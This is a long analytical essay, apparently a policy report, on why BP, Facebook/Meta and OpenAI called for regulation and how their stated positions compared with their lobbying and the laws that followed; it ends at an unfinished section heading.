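Investor pressure is the most familiar explanation for the reset, and Elliott Management, an American hedge fund known for forcing changes at companies, probably made it faster and deeper. Elliott wanted BP to spend less on renewables and more on fossil fuels. News broke in February 2025 that it had bought a stake in BP, and the reset followed within weeks. But BP had already weakened its plan two years earlier, and the press had reported in October 2024 that it was dropping the output target.

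Not all shareholders wanted more oil. In April 2026, shareholders went against the board's advice and cast 25.86% of votes at BP's annual meeting for a resolution asking the company to show that its new oil and gas projects would earn an adequate return. ACCR, which helped propose the resolution, calculates that the industry's spending on conventional exploration since 2000 has destroyed an average of 71 cents of value per dollar. ACCR is campaigning for a particular result, but the pension funds that joined it have an ordinary interest in profits.

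Poor returns from renewable energy explain more of the timing. Interest rates and equipment costs rose after 2021, which hurt wind farms in particular because their owners pay most of the cost before selling any power. Morningstar attributes much of BP's heavy debt to a shift toward renewables that failed to deliver the promised returns. The write-downs support this, though less strongly than their size suggests. An unfinished project is worth less to a company that has decided not to invest in it, so the retreat itself caused some of the losses.

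High prices made producing oil and gas more attractive. Prices rose steeply when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, shortly before Looney reduced the planned cut in production. They explain this first retreat better than the second, in February 2025, when BP moved further back toward oil even though it was much cheaper than at its 2022 peak. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East raised prices again and helped BP reduce its debt from $22.3 billion to about $14 billion in three months.

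Changes of leadership mattered less than they seem to. Looney weakened his own plan while he was still chief executive, and Auchincloss had been his finance chief throughout. O'Neill inherited a strategy that already put oil and gas first. New executives can abandon a predecessor's promise with less embarrassment, but BP was under pressure before Auchincloss and O'Neill took over.

Of the explanations for BP's return to oil, weak climate policy bears most directly on its calls for regulation. If governments had made fossil fuels expensive enough to reduce demand, BP would have had less to gain by returning to them. Browne told Murray that there was "a limit to what you can achieve alone". But the carbon prices BP supported were too low to reduce demand for oil. Washington's proposed maximum of $30 a ton would have added 27 cents to a gallon of gasoline, which few drivers would notice among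 ordinary price changes. A higher carbon price would have improved the returns on wind farms, but it would not have given an oil company any advantage over the utilities that also build them.

BP was also partly responsible for the policies being weak. In 2018 it helped defeat a carbon fee in Washington State that would have taken effect in 2020, and the state had no carbon price until its trading system started in 2023.

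## Facebook: the 2019 call for internet rules and what followed

Facebook called for regulation when regulators were already acting against it, whereas BP had called for climate policy in 1997, when hardly any government charged for carbon emissions. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. Two months later the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. On March 15, 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The company was also negotiating with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its handling of users' data, and in July 2019 it agreed to pay $5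 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

Two weeks after the Christchurch attacks, Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *The Internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas* (2019) in The Washington Post. He asked for "a more active role for governments and regulators" in harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (a user's right to move personal data from one service to another).

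This was a large change of position. Meyer (2019) recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* that Facebook had quietly lobbied against the GDPR and had told Germany that Facebook's own moderation made a hate-speech law unnecessary. Both efforts failed, and Meyer concluded that the company now saw regulation as inevitable. If so, the call was weak evidence that Facebook sincerely wanted rules, just as the oil companies' late support for methane rules was weak evidence of their sincerity.

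### Harmful content and elections

On harmful content, Zuckerberg suggested that outside bodies set standards and measure companies against them. Laws could set baselines for what was prohibited and require companies to build systems to keep such material to a minimum. He also wanted every major internet service to report its results quarterly. Facebook already published such reports, he noted, and was creating an independent body to hear appeals.

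A requirement to have such systems would have cost Facebook little. Zuckerberg said in February 2020 that 35,000 people worked on content review and security, on a budget larger than Facebook's revenue when it went public in 2012. That budget exceeded Twitter's 2019 revenue. A smaller network would have had to build such systems almost from scratch.

Letting governments define prohibited speech would have been a bigger concession, but it would also have let Facebook direct complaints about removed posts to legislators. The idea had almost no chance in the United States, because the First Amendment protects most hate speech and falsehoods. Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission and later its chairman, rejected the idea, replying that outsourcing censorship to the government would be unconstitutional.

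The EU has since passed the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Platforms must explain why they remove posts, hear appeals, publish regular reports and let users report illegal content. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Small firms are exempt from many of the duties. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content and to appeal effectively. Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, denied breaking the law.

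American law has changed much less. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 still protects websites from most liability for what users post. The main federal addition is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which Meta supported. It gives platforms 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent.

For elections, Zuckerberg wanted common standards for verifying political advertisers. He also wanted laws to cover ads about divisive issues as well as candidates, since foreign actors had often used them to interfere. Facebook was already verifying advertisers in many countries and keeping a searchable archive of their ads. Facebook had little money at stake. Zuckerberg estimated later in 2019 that politicians' ads would bring in less than 0.5% of the next year's revenue.

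The Honest Ads Act, an American bill, would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors to keep public files of political ads. Small competitors would have been exempt. Zuckerberg endorsed the bill in 2018, but The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) cites a Quartz report that Facebook lobbied against it in private. Congress never passed the bill, but federal election officials extended "paid for by" notices to more online ads in 2022.

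The EU passed a law on political advertising that took full effect in October 2025. Platforms must label each political ad, disclose who paid for it, and get a person's separate consent before using their personal data to target political ads. The law applies across the industry and covers issue ads that aim to influence votes or legislation, much as Zuckerberg had asked. Meta nevertheless ended political, electoral and social issue advertising in the EU, saying the requirements were unworkable. Google, which had similar objections, had already decided to do the same.

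### Privacy and data portability

Zuckerberg's most surprising request was for more countries to adopt the GDPR "as a common framework". The regulation requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see and delete the data it holds about them. Facebook had already paid for compliance in Europe. In 2018 it had also changed its terms to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America off contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would not cover them.

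Copying the GDPR in the United States would have cost many other firms more than Facebook. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford, told The Markup that Facebook and Google had compliance "all squared away", in the reporter's words, while many American firms would have to spend heavily to survive an investigation by European regulators. There is some direct evidence of this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for European visitors after the GDPR took effect. They also found that the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising vendors.

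The GDPR later cost Facebook more than it probably expected. The company had argued that showing personalized ads was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. In January 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator rejected that argument and fined Meta €390 million. In May it fined Meta another €1.2 billion, then the largest GDPR fine, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2019 Zuckerberg may have sincerely supported the GDPR as Facebook's lawyers interpreted it, but Meta fought the stricter interpretation, which threatened the way it made money.

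Facebook had already narrowed its request by 2021. Its fact sheet for American policymakers, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, still praised the GDPR but also named Virginia's new privacy law. That law generally lets companies use ordinary personal data for advertising unless a person opts out, and it does not let individuals sue. Facebook asked for uniform federal protections that would recognize "the value of personalized advertising". Congress has debated several privacy bills without passing a comprehensive law, and about 20 states have written their own.

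Data portability rules would have burdened Facebook even less. The company had let users download their information for years, and it belonged to the Data Transfer Project, which develops a common format for moving data between services. But people stay on a social network mainly because their friends use it. Facebook's tools did not let users transfer a friends list to a competitor, so moving their photos there would not have reconnected them with their friends.

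Privacy was a real obstacle to going further. A friends list contains information about other people, and Cambridge Analytica's data came from an app that had collected information about users' friends. Zuckerberg asked for clear rules on who was responsible for data as it moved between services, and Keller thought Facebook simply wanted someone with authority to decide. Such rules would also have limited Facebook's liability.

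The GDPR already included a right to data portability. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, now requires continuous, real-time data transfers and obliges WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to exchange messages with competing services that request it. Two small messaging apps were the first to connect, in late 2025. Congress has not passed a portability law, but Utah passed one in 2025. From July 2026, it requires social networks to let users take their connections with them, which is a more serious threat to an established network than anything Zuckerberg proposed.

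### The first reactions and the 2020 paper

*Mark Zuckerberg's call for internet rules only goes part way*, published by the American think tank Brookings, praised the article as "a noteworthy act of leadership" but objected to what it left out. Facebook operates in a two-sided market, collecting data from users and selling targeted advertising to businesses. Zuckerberg's proposals dealt only with the users' side. On the advertisers' side, Facebook's exclusive hold on its data kept prices up and competitors weak. The commentary recommended forcing companies to open their databases to rivals, which would have raised privacy problems of its own. Brookings disclosed that Facebook was one of its donors, which makes the criticism more credible than the praise.

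The omission became more important as governments turned to competition law. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that the agency had not proved a current monopoly. Losing the case would have cost the company far more than any of the rules Zuckerberg requested.

Others noticed that Zuckerberg wanted one set of rules for the world. Quodling (2019), in *Zuckerberg's 'new rules' for the internet must move from words to actions*, thought a single standard would be much cheaper for Facebook than dozens of national ones. Meyer accepted the practical case for common rules but doubted they were possible, since Europe and the United States balance privacy and free speech differently, and Russia had already turned Europe's "right to be forgotten" into a way for public figures to suppress information.

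In February 2020 Facebook expanded the first of its four requests into a policy paper, *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation* (Bickert, 2020). Monika Bickert, the company's vice president for content policy, asked how regulation could reduce harmful speech while protecting expression, how it could make platforms accountable, whether it should set performance targets, and whether it should define harmful content. She favored rules about systems and procedures, such as channels for reporting posts, published standards, appeals and regular disclosure of enforcement data.

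One possible target was to keep prevalence, the share of views that went to content that broke the rules, below an agreed threshold. If 5 of every 10,000 views were of such content, prevalence would be 0.05%. A regulator could compare that figure over time, but a company that wrote its own rules and counted its own violations would have considerable control over it. The paper also opposed "publisher liability" laws, which punish a platform for illegal speech by its users. It covered only regulation outside the United States, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Charting a Way Forward*.

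Zuckerberg took these ideas to Brussels the day the paper came out. The Jakarta Post (2020) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for industry, called them interesting but "not enough: too slow, too low in term of responsibilities". He also complained that Facebook had not addressed its market dominance. According to VentureBeat (2020), he told reporters, "It's not for us to adapt to this company."

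Specialists in online speech were more welcoming. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called the paper thoughtful and said it raised serious questions for regulators (Douek 2020, *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*). A commentary in Just Security argued that an ambitious reading of the paper could lead to a substantial, long-term transfer of Facebook's policymaking power, but acknowledged that the company had very little goodwill left. Neither Breton's reply nor these reviews depended on Zuckerberg's sincerity. Breton wanted stronger obligations, and the scholars thought Facebook had learned something about which obligations could work from moderating billions of posts.

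### The 2021 campaign and Frances Haugen

In 2021 Facebook advertised its support for new rules on television, in podcasts and on a key-copying machine in a supermarket. The usual message was that 25 years had passed since the last comprehensive internet regulations and it was time for an update. Campaign for Accountability's *Facebook Targets Washington Crowd Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony* counted 56 examples of Facebook sponsoring newsletters for political readers before Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress that March.

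Zuckerberg proposed to the committee that platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. A platform would not lose it just for missing one illegal post. The Markup found that most of Facebook's broader proposals matched its existing practices, such as publishing its moderation standards, accepting reports and appeals, and disclosing enforcement figures. Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that monitors technology companies, said Facebook was "conceding on a point that they've already lost", since campaigners had spent years demanding many of these measures.

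Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who helped write Section 230, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, thought Facebook wanted changes that would hurt its competitors. But the company's fact sheet asked for exceptions for smaller companies, which would have protected the start-ups Wyden was worried about. Medium-sized competitors might still have had to meet a standard modeled on Facebook. The exception counts in Facebook's favor, though the company was still asking for rules it already followed, which would have required little change on its part.

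The company's lobbying was harder to reconcile with its advertisements. It spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020, and only five other organizations spent more. It also funded the American Edge Project, which campaigned against new technology rules, according to *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. Senator Mark Warner, who had sponsored the Honest Ads Act and other technology bills, told The Markup that Facebook knew "exactly what it takes to get a bill passed" but had given his efforts only limited help, while sponsoring groups that undermined them.

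That autumn Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to regulators, Congress and the press. In one internal survey, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. This finding was self-reported and did not establish that Instagram caused the harm, but Facebook had not published it. Other documents described a program called cross-check, which shielded millions of prominent accounts from ordinary enforcement of Facebook's rules.

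Haugen told senators in October 2021 that they needed an agency with access to Facebook's data, because the company could otherwise choose what outsiders knew. Facebook disputed her account of its research and repeated that Congress should write new rules. The quarterly reports Zuckerberg had proposed would not have exposed most of what she revealed. Like DuPont with PFOA, Facebook controlled much of the evidence about its product, so legislators had good reason to want inspections as well as reports. The European Parliament also invited Haugen to testify while it was considering the Digital Services Act. She strengthened the case for audits and researcher access, which the Commission had proposed the year before.

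### The Oversight Board

Facebook carried out one of the ideas in the 2019 article itself. Its Oversight Board, a panel of academics, journalists, former politicians and other public figures, began accepting cases in October 2020. The board reviews whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up. Creating the board was an unusually direct attempt to build private authority, because Facebook hoped that users and governments would accept an outside panel's rulings on speech when they no longer accepted the company's own.

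Facebook set up a trust to fund its Oversight Board so that the company could not punish an unwelcome ruling by taking money back. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and, as Meta, promised another $150 million in 2022, to be paid over three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The trust cannot return the money, but Meta decides whether to add more.

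The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Its broader recommendations, such as changing a rule for all users, are advisory, and Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. Because its binding decisions cover so few disputes, most of its possible influence lies in its recommendations. The board cannot order changes to how Meta ranks posts or sells advertising.

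The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of the Board's recommendations as of August 2025. The percentages here are shares of the 315 recommendations in the report's table.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
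| Declined, including after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a higher figure. It counts 80% of 326 recommendations as ones Meta has committed to implement or to explore the feasibility of implementing, which includes some it may never carry out. Still, Meta has shown publicly that it fully or partly adopted a third of an outside body's advice, a substantial record for a company with no legal duty to adopt any of it. Some of the changes were large. After the board objected to Meta's near-blanket removal of posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") for people it had designated as dangerous, Meta relaxed the rule. The board's researchers then measured a 19.5% rise in widely viewed daily posts containing the word.

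The board has had less success when a decision mattered greatly to Meta. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but criticized the company for making it indefinite, and Facebook then limited it to two years. In January 2025 Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension, although the board had found that Facebook was justified in imposing it. In 2022 Meta had also withdrawn a request for the board's advice on content about the war in Ukraine, a decision the board called disappointing.

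Meta has also been giving the board less money. Its 2022 commitment averaged $50 million a year. The board's annual report lists a $30 million contribution in 2024, and Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports at least $30 million a year for three years. The latest top-up, in May 2026, was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the board's funding significantly this year, has signaled further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. Although the trust protects the board from sudden punishment, it cannot make Meta seek the board's advice, and Meta has been sending it fewer cases.

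No other large platform has joined the board, but the board's trust helped start Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator has certified to hear disputes about several platforms under the Digital Services Act. The center's decisions do not bind the platforms, but it may be the board's best chance of influence beyond Meta, because European law gives the center a role that does not depend on one company's continued interest.

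### The reversal of 2025

Zuckerberg began to distance himself from government involvement before Trump returned to office. In August 2024 he wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its use of independent fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. In 2019 he had asked governments to help set baselines for harmful content, but he now accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" through a growing number of laws and said Meta would work with President Trump to resist governments that pursued American companies.

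Meta announced the changes before the Oversight Board had reviewed them. In April 2025 the board criticized the company for acting hastily and asked it to study the effects, especially in countries in crisis. It also asked for results every six months on Community Notes, the replacement for fact-checking, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Volunteers write these notes, and a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful.

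After a year and a half, Meta reported 1.4 million American contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, about one note for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objected that these figures measure activity and are little evidence of whether the notes work. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries in September and that the board urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well.

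The following month the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had mistakenly removed a protest group's Instagram account before the American midterm elections and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the country's election campaign. After Brazil's 2022 vote, the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election efforts worked, and four years later Meta still had not done so. Zuckerberg had written in his 2019 article that public reporting on harmful content was as important as financial reporting.

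Meta has resisted European law over money as well as speech. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalized ads. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the decision was in effect a tariff on an American company. The comparison was useful to Meta because the US administration was threatening tariffs over foreign digital rules. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans an option with less personalized advertising from January 2026. It also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models in July 2025.

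Several explanations are plausible. Meta was facing a federal antitrust trial and wanted the new president's goodwill, and it had learned that European rules could affect its advertising business. Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said, since he gave a long speech defending free expression in October 2019, seven months after his call for regulation. But a belief in free speech does not explain the company's objections to rules on data and advertising, which fit its commercial interests better.

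### Age checks and state AI laws

Meta still asks for regulation when the duty would fall mainly on someone else. Since 2023 it has called for laws that make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Apple and Google run the two main app stores. In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws of this kind, and members of Congress introduced a federal version. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a group campaigning for such laws.

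The idea has some merit, since a parent could confirm a child's age once instead of doing so for dozens of apps, and fewer companies would need to collect identity documents. But people can use Instagram through a web browser without using an app store, and the store cannot control what a child sees after installing the app. Apple and Google objected that the laws would make them share children's ages with app developers that had no need to know them. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

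Meta would have some duties under these laws, because developers must use the age information they receive. The laws would place a greater burden on two companies with which Meta has long-standing disputes. One is Apple, which in 2021 began letting iPhone users refuse tracking across apps. Meta expected that change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Like the coffee chains that supported limits on power plants, Meta is asking government to regulate mostly other companies, and on this subject its advocacy has helped produce laws.

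Meta's political money has gone mainly towards limiting state AI regulation. The company put $65 million into four super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. The groups supported candidates from both parties, particularly in states considering AI bills or limits on data centers, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relays New York Times reporting. The largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, received $45 million from Meta, and a California group received $20 million. They returned $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

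Meta also spent a record amount lobbying California officials in 2025, as technology companies tried to soften AI rules there. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, calculated that technology interests had supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in the state's legislative races. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs in November lost, a count that covers the industry's groups and not just Meta's.

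Opposing a patchwork of state laws is consistent with the 2019 article, in which Zuckerberg warned against rules that varied by country and state. But his interest in a binding alternative has changed. In September 2026 he signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI.

### Did the call change any law?

The best case that Facebook's call influenced later rules rests on the Digital Services Act. European legislators regulated platforms' systems and procedures by requiring published standards, reporting channels, appeals and regular disclosures. Facebook's Monika Bickert had recommended all of these ten months before the Commission proposed the law in December 2020. Legislators also kept platforms' protection from automatic liability for users' posts, as Facebook had wanted.

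Facebook also had a plausible way to influence them. In early 2019 it let French officials study how it moderated content, an effort Zuckerberg mentioned in his article. In May the officials recommended that regulators supervise platforms' systems, roughly as they supervise banks, instead of judging individual posts. France later supported a strong European law. Facebook may have helped convince officials that supervising systems was the practical way to regulate billions of posts, which would be an example of expert authority.

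European officials had other sources for the ideas they shared with Facebook, which weakens the case that the company influenced their rules. The EU had protected platforms from automatic liability since 2000, and Germany had required reporting channels and regular disclosures since 2017. Britain published plans for a "duty of care" nine days after Zuckerberg's article, but had been preparing them for more than a year. Breton publicly rejected Facebook's proposals as inadequate, and European officials later added audits, risk assessments and large fines that the company had not requested. Documents showing that officials changed a draft because of Facebook's advice would make the case much stronger.

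The U.S. Congress adopted none of Zuckerberg's proposals in the four areas. Senators from both parties treated his support for reforming Section 230 as a reason for suspicion, and they trusted Haugen's account of the company more than his. Scholars who took the 2020 paper seriously respected Facebook's knowledge of content moderation, which did not require them to trust its motives. This limited respect was the clearest deference Facebook gained by calling for regulation. State legislators gave Meta more of what it wanted by passing app store laws, but parents' groups were also pressing for those laws and Meta was funding the campaign, so the votes are better evidence of lobbying influence than of Meta's authority.

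## OpenAI: from the 2023 licensing proposal to the 2026 call for mandatory rules

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first asked to be regulated in May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old. Facebook had asked for rules that regulators were already writing, but the United States had no law on advanced AI models when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a federal agency that could take away his company's license. Over the next two years, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, asked the federal government to override state AI laws and argued against requiring approval before release. In September 2026 it again asked Congress for mandatory rules, but it proposed a much weaker federal body than the one Altman had described in 2023.

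### The licensing proposal

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability and let it revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. The standards would require a model to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it could copy itself onto outside computers. He would also require audits by independent experts.

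Altman told the senators that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used in training, but that he would rather base it on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. Regulators can calculate computing power before training starts, but a fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve. A threshold based on abilities relates more directly to the harm, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

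Later that month, Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, wrote a post about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, and suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. They did not want these controls to apply to models well below the capability threshold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

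The senators welcomed Altman's testimony. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted the remark but argued that the licensing plan was not ready. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported the idea of a federal agency.

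OpenAI gave up very little to earn the praise. Altman had described an agency in some detail, but there was no bill to create it, so his testimony was unlikely to bind the company soon. A license is also the kind of control over entry that Stigler thought established firms want most. Altman's threshold would have exempted most start-ups, but any company that caught up with OpenAI would have needed the agency's permission to go further.

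### The EU's AI Act

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that Time magazine had obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, OpenAI staff had told Commission officials they were worried that the draft AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk" by default, a label that carried duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

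OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also asked for exemptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that left out the amendment and placed a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied similarly, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to the result.

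Most of this lobbying took place before ChatGPT existed and at least eight months before Altman's testimony, so it is weak evidence that he was asking for rules in Washington while fighting them in Brussels. A company can want strict rules for far more powerful models and light ones for GPT-3 without contradicting itself, and that is roughly what Altman's threshold implied. His remarks that May are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act, then said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

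### Opposition in California and a new tone in Washington

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, gave OpenAI its first chance to support a binding American law on the most capable models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a developer that broke the rules if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill was milder than Altman's plan in that it did not require a license, but it exposed developers to lawsuits, which he had not proposed.

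In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for the most capable models should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that Kwon had not criticized a single provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

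Kwon's preference for federal law was at least consistent with Altman's testimony. That summer OpenAI also endorsed a Senate bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. But the institute's tests were voluntary, so OpenAI was supporting a federal bill that would not have bound it over a state bill that would have. Neither bill became law.

In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. It had proposed licensing in 2023. Its 2025 submission on national AI policy instead proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would share information and models with the federal government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

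Altman went further when he returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers there as "largely friendly and deferential". Altman warned against regulation that would slow American companies down, and said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had proposed tests that a model must pass before release.

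OpenAI was still trying to soften state rules in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The next month, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

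### Brockman's political spending

Greg Brockman's political donations are personal, and OpenAI has treated them as separate from its own positions. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. He was also one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started that August with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws.

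A political group funded partly by OpenAI's president made Alex Bores one of its first targets. Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's safety law for the most capable AI models. OpenAI now lists the act among the laws it has supported. The company didn't pay for the campaign against Bores, so the spending doesn't prove that its support was insincere. But legislators considering a similar bill could see that sponsoring one might bring them well-funded opposition, which weakens the effect of OpenAI's endorsements whatever the company intended.

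In November 2026 Altman told The New York Times that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### The June 2026 blueprint

The state bills OpenAI supported in early 2026 included one that would have protected the company by limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI testified for the bill in April. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law.

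Two months later OpenAI published a full plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that the plan appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI security and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

The plan gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. CAISI could not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway without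 penalty.

Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they followed the rules, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure their unreleased models against theft. Separate assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters such as models used only internally, and would track progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

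| | Altman's 2023 testimony | March 2025 submission | June 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal power over releases | An agency licenses the most capable models and can revoke a license | None; cooperation is voluntary | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models but cannot block them |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Required every year for large developers |
| State AI laws | Not part of the plan | Federal relief for developers that cooperate | Preempted on the most severe risks |

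The blueprint was stricter and more detailed than anything OpenAI had proposed since 2023. It was also consistent with Altman's 2025 Senate testimony, because a mandatory evaluation without a veto is not government approval. OpenAI did change its language on lawsuits. In April it had testified for limits on liability, but in June it wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility", which still allows for narrower protection.

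### The September request

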